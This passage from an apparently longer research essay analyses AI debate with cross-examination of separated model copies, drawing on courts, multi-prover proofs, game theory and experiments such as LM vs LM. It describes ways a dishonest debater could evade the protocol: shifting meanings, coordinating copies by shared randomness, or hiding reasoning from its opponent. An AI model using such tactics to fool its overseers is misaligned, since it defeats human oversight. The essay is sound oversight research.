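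A language model may carry that burden more easily, since it can reread its earlier answers during the conversation. Every persona in this test is also invented, even those that never contradict themselves, so the number of contradictions measures how consistently the model plays a role.

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, used a similar method to find factual errors. They took the idea from the law and quote the question "Were you lying then or are you lying now?" One model, the examinee, makes a claim. Another, the examiner, asks about it and may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. The examinee sees the earlier rounds whenever it answers. In one example, the examinee claims that "The Greek god of marriage is Hera" but says under questioning that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim.

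The researchers tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. They again measured F1, but only for detecting false claims. They compared cross-examination with simpler methods, such as asking the model whether it was sure or telling it to say "I don't know" when unsure. When ChatGPT examined its own claims on the PopQA set, cross-examination scored 85.4, while the best simpler method scored 65.2.

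F1 makes the method look better than it is on hard questions. GPT-3 got 56% of the PopQA questions wrong, so an examiner that rejected every claim would have an F1 of about 72. A single cross-examination by GPT-3 scored 72.2. It could tell true claims from false ones to some extent, since 75.5% of the claims it rejected were false, but the F1 score hardly reflects this. The evidence for the method is much stronger on LAMA, an easier set where GPT-3 got only 20% wrong. Rejecting every claim there would score about 34, while cross-examination scored 74.1.

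Cross-examination also used much more computation than the simpler methods, which used a single answer or one extra query. The examiner asked six or seven questions on average, and the best results came from running the whole examination three times and taking a majority vote. None of the simpler methods used the same number of queries, for example to ask the original question repeatedly and check whether the answers agreed.

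Cohen and colleagues say that follow-up questions were important, but most of the apparent gain from them may have come from repeating the examination. For GPT-3 on the Natural Questions dataset, removing follow-ups lowered F1 from 78.0 to 68.3, but the higher score came from a majority vote over three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. The three examinations differed because the researchers sampled different follow-up questions each time, so removing the follow-ups also removed most of the benefit of voting. On PopQA, a single examination with follow-ups beat the version without them by about four points. On the other two datasets, the difference was a point or less.

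The researchers also read 96 examinations closely. In about half, the examiner asked nearly the same question twice, which can expose a model that is guessing. The test is weaker when the examinee can look at its first answer and repeat it, whereas a fresh copy would have to produce the answer again.

In about 80% of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered a supporting question falsely. For example, when asked about the claim that an octahedron has eight corners, the examinee again said eight (the correct number is six). Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has false beliefs that agree with one another. Such a model resembles a sincerely mistaken witness. Fresh copies would not have fixed this failure, the most common one, because they would share the same false beliefs.

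In another test, the researchers told models to give false answers and then examined those answers. With the majority vote, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its own false claims, depending on the question set. This test is closer to catching a deliberate lie, but the examinee got no reward for maintaining the lie. The test also contained no true claims, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

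### Provers who cannot see each other's answers

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, come closest to testing the separation of provers. They trained neural networks to act as provers and verifiers under several sets of rules. In one, a verifier questions a single prover who always argues for accepting. In another, the verifier questions two such provers separately, and each sees only its own conversation with the verifier. They also tested a version of debate, where one prover argues for accepting and the other for rejecting.

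The main task was to decide whether a Python program correctly solved a problem. The researchers used 4,877 problems, each with a correct program and a copy into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug, with a median of seven character edits. They kept a tenth of the programs, about 975, for testing. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, with messages of up to 150 words. Over eight rounds, the researchers retrained the models on conversations in which they had earned a reward.

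Questioning a single prover and questioning two separated provers improved accuracy the most, each by about 11% over a verifier trained to work alone. The second prover therefore brought no clear benefit in average accuracy, but it did help with the hardest cases. The researchers ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. There were fewest of these with two separated provers.

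This could be an effect of separating the provers, but the two-prover version also gave the verifier a second source of answers and more text to read. A fair test would add a version in which both provers argue for accepting and can read each other's answers. If the verifier still did better when the provers were separated, the difference would be due to separation.

The comparison with debate is harder to interpret because the protocols differ in both the provers' goals and what the provers can see. Hammond and Adam-Day's leading explanation for debate's lower average accuracy is that arguing that a program has one bug is easier than arguing that every line is right. They do not attribute the lower accuracy to a lack of separation between the provers. The verifier already tended to reject programs, and training made this worse because the researchers kept only the conversations where the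 verifier had guessed correctly. When they replaced some of its guesses with the right answer during training, debate did particularly well on the hardest cases.

It is also unclear whether the verifier used the separation between the provers. In one transcript from before training, it asks one prover how the program handles two different counts and asks the other whether the program can return a number above a certain limit. The answers cannot contradict each other because they are about different things. A verifier that never asks overlapping questions, unlike the one in the three-colour test, cannot check one prover's answers against the other's.

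Training could in principle teach a verifier to ask such questions. Even then, both provers would be versions of GPT-4o with similar training, so they might make the same mistake about a program without communicating. The verifier in this experiment had to find its own strategy, without the encoding that the multi-prover theorem relies on.

Hammond and Adam-Day also tried a simpler task, in which the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points and links were the same apart from the order of their points. They used 10,000 pairs of networks. The verifier learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly with a single prover, but did not improve with debate or two separated provers. They say the task suits a single prover because the verifier can pick a point in one network and ask for the matching point in the other. This strategy was harder to learn with more provers. Two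 separated provers can in theory prove more than a single prover can, but a verifier in training may learn less from them.

### The comparison that is missing

The 2020 rule should be easy to test on language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that developers would not have to run several models at once. They could question the same model after deleting the earlier debate from its context, the text it takes as input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) likewise describes the rule as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate.

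The theoretical paper *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses "cross-examination" differently, to mean Bob's right to challenge a probability that Alice has stated.

An experiment that isolated the effect of separation would need at least three versions of the same debate.

1. Bob attacks Alice's argument without asking questions.
2. Bob first questions Alice, who has read the whole debate.
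3. Bob first puts the same number of questions to copies of Alice whose context ends with the claim he is asking about.

Comparing versions 1 and 2 would measure the effect of the questions, including the extra text and computation they bring, and comparing versions 2 and 3 would measure what separation adds. Comparing only versions 1 and 3 would not distinguish the two effects.

One of Hammond and Adam-Day's debates contains the kind of ambiguity the rule is meant to catch. The provers were discussing a program that counted "unique" sets of questions. It counted only sets that occurred exactly once, but one prover argued that the task was to count every different set. For the sets A, A and B, the program would return 1 and the other method would return 2.

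Suppose the task asks for the number of different sets. Alice claims that the program counts the unique sets and so does what the task asks. If "unique" means "occurring once", her first claim is true but the conclusion does not follow, and if it means "different", the conclusion would follow but the first claim is false. In version 2, Bob shows that the program returns 1 for A, A and B, then asks Alice what she meant. She can answer "occurring once", so that her first claim remains true. In version 3, Bob asks a copy of Alice that has not seen his example, so the copy does not know which answer is safer.

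If version 3 puts a question to ten fresh copies of Alice, version 2 should also draw ten independent answers from the Alice who has read the whole debate. Disagreement among the fresh copies may show that Alice is unsure, but disagreement among the version 2 answers might show the same thing. If only version 3 repeats the question, it might do better for that reason alone, as the majority vote did in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

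The researchers would also have to decide what a saved copy keeps. Many models now reason in private before they answer, as the debaters trained by Kenton and colleagues did. If Alice chose a meaning while reasoning, a copy that keeps this reasoning can report her choice. A copy that sees only the published claim has to interpret it as any other reader would, and might contradict an honest Alice who meant something definite but unusual. The rule Barnes described is about what Alice would have said immediately after writing the claim, so the copy should keep her reasoning up to that moment.

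The experiment should also train separate debaters under each version, because a model that nobody has rewarded for winning may rarely shift its meaning, leaving few shifts for the rule to catch. It should count how often honest debaters lose as well as how often dishonest ones win. Some of the questions should depend on wording. On problems like those used by Elasky and colleagues, where one critique provided nearly all the benefit of debate, even an effective rule might make no visible difference.

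Detecting a modest effect would require a fairly large sample. If cross-examination by separated copies raised the judge's accuracy from 75% to 80%, an experiment would need roughly 1,100 debates in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same questions in every version could reduce that number. A model could judge that many debates cheaply, but with human judges, three versions would require about 3,300 judgments, more than six times the number of people in Carro and colleagues' five experiments combined.

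## Do courts and proofs supply the same mechanism?

Someone who thinks that courts and multi-prover proofs gave AI debate the same device could argue as follows.

1. Courts and multi-prover proofs both expose lies through inconsistency.
2. Inconsistency appears because a liar cannot foresee the questions.
3. Debate cross-examination keeps both features.

If this is right, the long experience of the courts and the theorems about separated provers are evidence about the same mechanism, and AI debate can draw on both. Daniel's questioning of the two elders fits the argument well, but a comparison of four arrangements suggests that courtroom cross-examination fits it less well.

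| | Courtroom cross-examination | Witness exclusion | Multi-prover proof | Debate cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The opposing side's lawyer | Lawyers for both sides, one witness at a time | The verifier, at random | The opposing debater |
| Are the parties opposed? | Yes | The two sides are, but witnesses for one side may be allies | No, the provers are allies | Yes, but copies of one debater are allies |
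| What those questioned remember | Everything asked so far, as far as human memory allows | Their own testimony and anything they heard outside court | Their shared plan and their own questions | Everything up to the claim and nothing after it |
| Who is kept apart | Nobody | Witnesses, until they testify | The provers, during questioning | Copies of one debater, from each other and from the later debate |
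| What counts as being caught | The jury stops believing the witness | Accounts differ more than honest memories would | The answers fail a fixed test | Copies contradict each other, or the meaning they agree on makes a claim false |

Debate cross-examination has the hostile questioner of a trial, but it handles memory and separation much as a proof does.

### Contradiction or commitment

"Inconsistency" explains only part of why a liar loses. The threat of contradiction makes the liar settle on one answer, which can then be shown to be wrong. In the four-point colouring test, Carol and Dave do best by memorising the same colouring, so they never contradict each other. But their colouring breaks the rule by making two linked points red, and the verifier catches them when it happens to ask about those two points. In the debate about primes, the copies of Alice likewise agree on what "between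 5 and 10" means, and Bob wins because that meaning makes her count wrong.

A liar must either contradict herself or commit to an account that someone can show to be false. This holds in court too. The driver who insists that he watched the traffic light contradicts his own statement to the police. If he had told the police the same story, the lawyer could still disprove it with a photograph of him looking at his phone.

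Lawyers also use cross-examination to get witnesses to admit simple facts, such as that the street was dark. Barnes and colleagues hoped that debaters could similarly question each other before the main argument to establish a set of claims that both accept. The judge could then take those claims as true.

### Two kinds of ignorance

The idea that liars fail because they cannot foresee the questions is less secure. A reader of the post by Barnes and colleagues described a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions to work it out. The first player can cheat by changing the word whenever the guesser gets close, as long as the new word fits every answer so far. Suppose she starts with "dog" and has said that the word names a four-legged pet. When the guesser asks whether it barks, she says no and switches to "cat". She avoids contradicting herself without having foreseen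 the question, because she only has to remember her answers and know enough words.

Surprise alone therefore can't catch a liar with a good memory and a quick mind. The guesser would do better to ask a partner who had agreed on "dog" beforehand but had not heard the questions.

Two changes to the rules show how far courts and proofs differ. The first is to give the liars a complete list of possible questions a month in advance. This would help lying witnesses a great deal, since the pairs who invented a restaurant lunch matched as well as honest pairs on the questions they expected. Carol and Dave already know every question the verifier might ask and how likely each one is, so the list would not help them.

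If the liars can hear all the questions the verifier or lawyer has asked so far, nothing changes for a witness under cross-examination, who has heard them all anyway. But if Carol knows which point the verifier has asked Dave about, she and Dave can pass the colouring test every time, as a single prover could.

Debate cross-examination works like a multi-prover proof in both cases. Alice may know that Bob will ask what "between" means, but she still has to choose a meaning. If her copy could read the later debate, it could choose whichever meaning was safe.

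Despite its name, debate cross-examination is therefore most like the courtroom practice of excluding witnesses. In cross-examination itself, lawyers come closest to the debate rule when they hide a document until the witness has committed to a story. But the driver still remembers all his answers when he is shown the police report, so he can look for an explanation that fits them, which Alice's copy cannot do.

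### An opponent from the courts and separation from proofs

A rival reading is that courts and proofs supply different mechanisms. Courts supply an opponent who knows where to look, and proofs supply separation between provers, which explains why the design needs both. Without Bob, the verifier would have to pick conditions at random, and if only one in 10³⁰ were broken, it would almost never find it. Two-prover proofs solve this problem with an algebraic encoding, but the encoding does not work when the conditions depend on human judgment. Without separation, Alice could adjust her answers to whatever Bob attacked.

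The rival reading is weaker as history. Debate already had an opponent in 2018, before anyone added cross-examination, and complexity theorists had used opponents for decades. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 1997 work by Feige and Kilian in which two competing provers try to convince a polynomial-time verifier. Courts also practise separation, so it did not have to come from proofs.

The comparison between Bob and a lawyer is also loose. A lawyer has documents and a client's account, but probably didn't witness the events and often has to ask questions to find the weak points in a story. The theory of debate cross-examination assumes that Bob knows everything Alice knows, including how her copies will answer. Obfuscated arguments show, however, that Bob may not know where the error is even when he is sure that Alice is wrong. He also lacks a lawyer's separate source of information. The cyclist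 can tell her lawyer things that the driver doesn't know, whereas Bob and Alice are the same model and may be ignorant of the same facts.

The two sources are also not fully independent. Ben-Or and colleagues explained their proofs by describing police officers who question two suspects in separate rooms. Anyone who finds separation convincing in both criminal investigations and proofs may be relying on the same intuition twice. But any influence came from police questioning rather than courtroom cross-examination, where an opposing lawyer questions witnesses, usually one at a time.

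Ben-Or and colleagues also gave a banking example, in which a customer puts two bank cards into a machine that stops the cards from communicating while they prove who the customer is. The theorems don't depend on either story, so the proofs would still be valid if police officers turned out to be bad at catching liars by questioning them in separate rooms.

### Three hard cases

Suppose everyone being questioned sincerely believes the same falsehood. Witnesses who have talked to each other may agree on a detail that one of them never saw, and separating them at trial is too late to reveal this. Believing in their faulty colouring would help Carol and Dave no more than lying about it, because the verifier checks their answers against the links, whatever they believe. Copies of Alice would agree with each other, and Bob would probably share their mistake and not object.

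If courts and proofs used the same mechanism, a shared error should affect them in the same way. The rival reading fits this case better. Separating people can hold them to one account, but something else has to test whether that account is true. The verifier in the colouring proof has a precise rule for this test, while in debate the test depends on Bob and the judge.

Rehearsing a false story also has different effects in these arrangements. Rehearsal is a lying witness's main defence in court, but multi-prover proofs are designed to work however much the provers rehearse. In debate, training is a form of rehearsal. It might teach Alice always to use "the iceberg's displacement" for the ice alone, so that every copy of her gives the same answer. Bob would then know which step to attack, so a consistent story would protect Alice only if he could not find what is wrong with it, as in an obfuscated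 argument.

Neither reading deals well with an honest debater whose copies disagree about something obscure. Barnes and colleagues point out that "displacement" in the iceberg debate could also include the air that the top of the iceberg pushes aside. Even the iceberg's weight is ambiguous, since the surrounding air lifts it very slightly. An honest Alice can explain why the water level stays the same without considering either ambiguity. If Bob asks ten of her copies about one of them, the copies might split evenly, and he could present the split to the judge as a contradiction.

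A liar who chooses between two meanings at random would produce the same pattern of answers, so more copies would not help the judge tell the two cases apart. The judge has to decide whether Alice's argument depends on the point in dispute.

Honest provers in a formal proof do not have this problem, because they can agree on a complete solution beforehand. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that any two-prover proof can be redesigned so that the verifier always accepts a true statement. Trials are a better guide to this problem than proofs, because honest witnesses often disagree and juries have to decide which differences matter.

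### Are copies of one model separate?

Copies of Alice have the same training and the same memory of the debate up to her claim. A multi-prover proof allows this similarity, since its provers may share any plan they like. The only restriction is that they can't learn about each other's questions and answers once the questioning starts.

Copies can be separate in this sense without being independent sources of evidence. Suppose two witnesses each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. If they agree, the chance that they are right rises to 94%. But if ten copies of a model all rely on the same belief, which has an 80% chance of being true, their agreement shows only what Alice thinks or means, and the chance that the belief is true stays at 80%.

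A fresh copy also relies on someone else to supply its memory. Ben-Or and colleagues discuss a version of their model in which provers remember nothing and receive a record of the conversation with each question. These provers can't check that the record is genuine, so a dishonest questioner could mislead them. In debate, Bob might trick an honest copy into contradicting itself by altering the transcript it reads. The system should therefore restore the copy's context itself and let Bob add only his question.

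A question can reveal what the questioner plans to check. The verifier in the colouring test asks only "What colour is point 3?", whichever test it is running, so the question does not reveal the test. Bob writes his own questions, and he might ask, "Does the displacement include the air, given that the tub overflows only if the total increases?" This tells the copy which part of the argument he is thinking of attacking. It does little harm if he has not yet chosen a part, because he can wait for the answer and attack the other one. It does more harm in a later round, when he is already committed to one part and asks an old copy about a phrase in it. He can reduce the risk by asking neutral questions or by asking before he chooses.

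Some protocols also need the copies to behave unpredictably. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version that allows for disagreement between people, a copy of each debater supplies a random number. But a language model may pick some numbers more often than others, and its opponent, being the same model, might predict which. A dishonest debater could then choose its own number to control the total of the two. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the theorem in Lean, they used an outside source of random numbers instead.

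### How consistently models answer

Cross-examination works best if honest copies nearly always agree. Researchers have not measured how often honest copies of a debater agree, but they have asked language models the same questions repeatedly and in different words.

Models answer fairly consistently when the wording stays the same. *CogGym* (2026), which compares people and models on psychological experiments, found that answers varied much less between repeated runs of one model than between different people. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested several models five times each on questions about Scrum, a way of organising software projects. A model's overall score typically varied by well under one percentage point, though individual answers may have varied more, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. The study also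 cautions that a model can be consistently wrong, for example by misreading a restrictive word every time.

Open-ended questions produce less agreement. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. Each run started with an empty context, much as a fresh copy would. Answers to factual questions had a similarity score of 0.92, while answers to questions that asked for a justification scored 0.55. Answers can differ in wording and still be consistent, but the judge would have to work out whether they contradict each other. Bob should therefore ask a copy to choose between definite meanings rather than to explain itself.

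Rewording a question can make more difference. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions about facts and mathematics. They used one of these models, GPT-4.1-mini, to write paraphrases and filtered out any that seemed to change the meaning. Human annotators who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed 92% to 98% of the time that the two questions meant the same thing. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so that differences between answers came from the wording.

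Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points. But depending on the model and test, up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results, and on up to 23% of questions, the model was marked right on the original wording and wrong on most of the paraphrases, or the reverse. For factual questions, the researchers recorded only whether each answer was correct, incorrect or missing, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement. The models included GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, which are now far behind the best, and newer models may do better.

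Rewording seems to change answers less when the questions are about values. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to paraphrased value questions about 85% of the time. The model Scout did so about 90% of the time, and eight other models always did. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording all 18 items of a questionnaire barely changed the average scores of eight models. Faghih and colleagues note that a fixed set of options leaves less room for answers to vary. A model is also more likely to give inconsistent answers about a fact it has learned poorly than about an opinion it expresses often.

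A debater can repeat an answer consistently without having a coherent position. Scout was more likely than people to repeat its answer to an identical question, but it was also more likely to agree with two opposite statements about personality. If Alice did the same, ten copies of her could all agree that "displacement" includes the air, and ten others could all agree that it doesn't. Bob can use this against a liar, but it would damage an honest debater just as much.

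Under strict rules, even rare mistakes can make an honest debater lose. The protocol for exponentially long solutions asks ten copies about each of three variables and rejects Alice if any two disagree. If an honest Alice's copies each had a 1% chance of giving the wrong value, she would lose about 26% of the time. The verifier could instead ask 20 copies about each variable and require at least 16 to agree. An honest Alice would then almost never lose, and a liar would win at most about 1.8% of the time. This works only if honest mistakes are rare and random, so it does not help when a question is so obscure that honest copies split evenly.

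### Predictable to copies, unpredictable to Bob

A lying Alice has to match her own copies while surprising Bob. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game therefore has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing only their own.

Game theorists have studied similar problems with players who forget. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a standard approach that treats a forgetful player as a team of separate instances, each acting on its own. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mention one such case, in which copies of an AI do not know what other copies knew. They illustrate the difficulty with a forgetful footballer taking a penalty. She chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before kicking. She can score only if the two choices match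 and the goalkeeper dives the other way.

If she tosses a coin each time, her choices match half the time, and the goalkeeper goes the wrong way in half of those cases, so she scores a quarter of the time. Against a goalkeeper who dives at random, she would score half the time by always choosing left. But a goalkeeper who knew that would always dive left, and one of them always has a reason to change strategy.

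The same thing happens in the small puzzle with three variables and eight conditions, each ruling out one combination. Suppose Alice claims to have a solution, although none exists. With ten copies per variable, she wins at most 0.3% of the time if she fixes her strategy first and Bob knows it when he names a condition. If Bob fixes his strategy first, his best strategy is to name a condition at random. Alice can then have every copy answer from the same combination, which breaks only one condition, and she wins seven times out of eight.

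Tewolde and colleagues prove that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the order in which the players choose their strategies makes no difference to the best result each can guarantee. In this puzzle the order makes a large difference, so Barnes and colleagues' suspicion is correct, at least here. Letting Alice admit that there is no solution and accept a draw wouldn't help, because whatever fixed strategy Bob used, she would still do better by lying.

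Tewolde and colleagues note that an equilibrium returns if the footballer can use one coin toss for both choices, though they exclude this because it amounts to a kind of memory. For debate, a shared coin toss would be worse than having no equilibrium. Alice could secretly pick one of the eight combinations at random, and all her copies would answer from it. Bob could only guess which one she had picked, so she would win seven times out of eight, and the equilibrium would reward lying.

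This could happen if the saved copies keep private reasoning that Bob can't read. They may need that reasoning to report what Alice meant, so Bob should be able to read it too. He could then see which combination she picked and name the condition it breaks.

The 2020 rules also let Bob ask questions before he attacks. In the small puzzle, he could ask copies for all three values and then name the condition that the usual answers break. This strategy would beat nearly any lie, so Bob would not need to know how Alice planned to lie, and honesty would be close to an equilibrium. A phrase with two possible meanings is just as easy to check. But with 2¹⁰⁰ variables, Bob could not ask about them all and would again have to predict what the copies would say. The equilibrium worry is therefore more serious for the very long solutions that give cross-examination its theoretical power than for the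 ambiguities it was meant to fix.

A weaker kind of equilibrium always exists, in which no player could do better by changing only one of their choices. The footballer who tosses two coins against a goalkeeper who dives at random meets this condition, although she would score twice as often if she always chose left. Training that makes small adjustments might stall at such an equilibrium or keep cycling between strategies.

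Developers would need to know which of these happens. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One of its four main claims is that training has come close to a global equilibrium of the game. The sketch relies on a different debate protocol, but a developer using cross-examination could not make that claim if the game had no equilibrium.

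### What each analogy can support

If the project Chelsea Voss remembered was about multi-prover proofs or something close to them, then proofs contributed the idea of questioning someone who doesn't know what came later. They also show what separation requires. A designer who knows how much a single leaked bit can help Carol and Dave will look for leaks in Bob's questions and in what the copies remember.

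The two-prover theorem adds little evidence for debate with cross-examination, because such debate has its own theorem with different assumptions. Under that theorem, a false claim about even an enormous solution will almost always fail if copies of Alice answer independently and without knowing the later debate, and if Bob can predict their answers and find a condition that their usual answers break. The theorem is not evidence that language models meet these assumptions.

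Courts may have given AI debate only the name "cross-examination", though they are a familiar example of hostile questioning in front of someone who knows less than the people arguing. Trials and experiments with lying witnesses are weak evidence that cross-examination will catch lying models, because as far as it works on people, it seems to depend on limits of memory and attention that models may not share. The children who gave up correct answers under pressure are more useful as a warning, because they show that a rule can harm honest speakers while appearing to expose liars. An experiment on debate can check for this harm by counting the honest debaters who lose.

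Research on jurors may apply more directly, because the judge in AI debate is often a person too. Comparing two answers is easier than interpreting a witness's manner, and this should hold for debate judges as well as jurors. But a debate judge and a jury have different jobs. In the 2021 interview with AXRP, Barnes explained that a debate transcript need not be convincing by itself. The judge can assume that any unchallenged claim is true, because a strong opponent would have attacked it if it were false. A jury can't be sure that the lawyers will challenge every false claim, and it has to get this defendant's case right. Debate training can work despite some wrong verdicts, as long as judges prefer honesty to any given dishonest strategy more than half the time.
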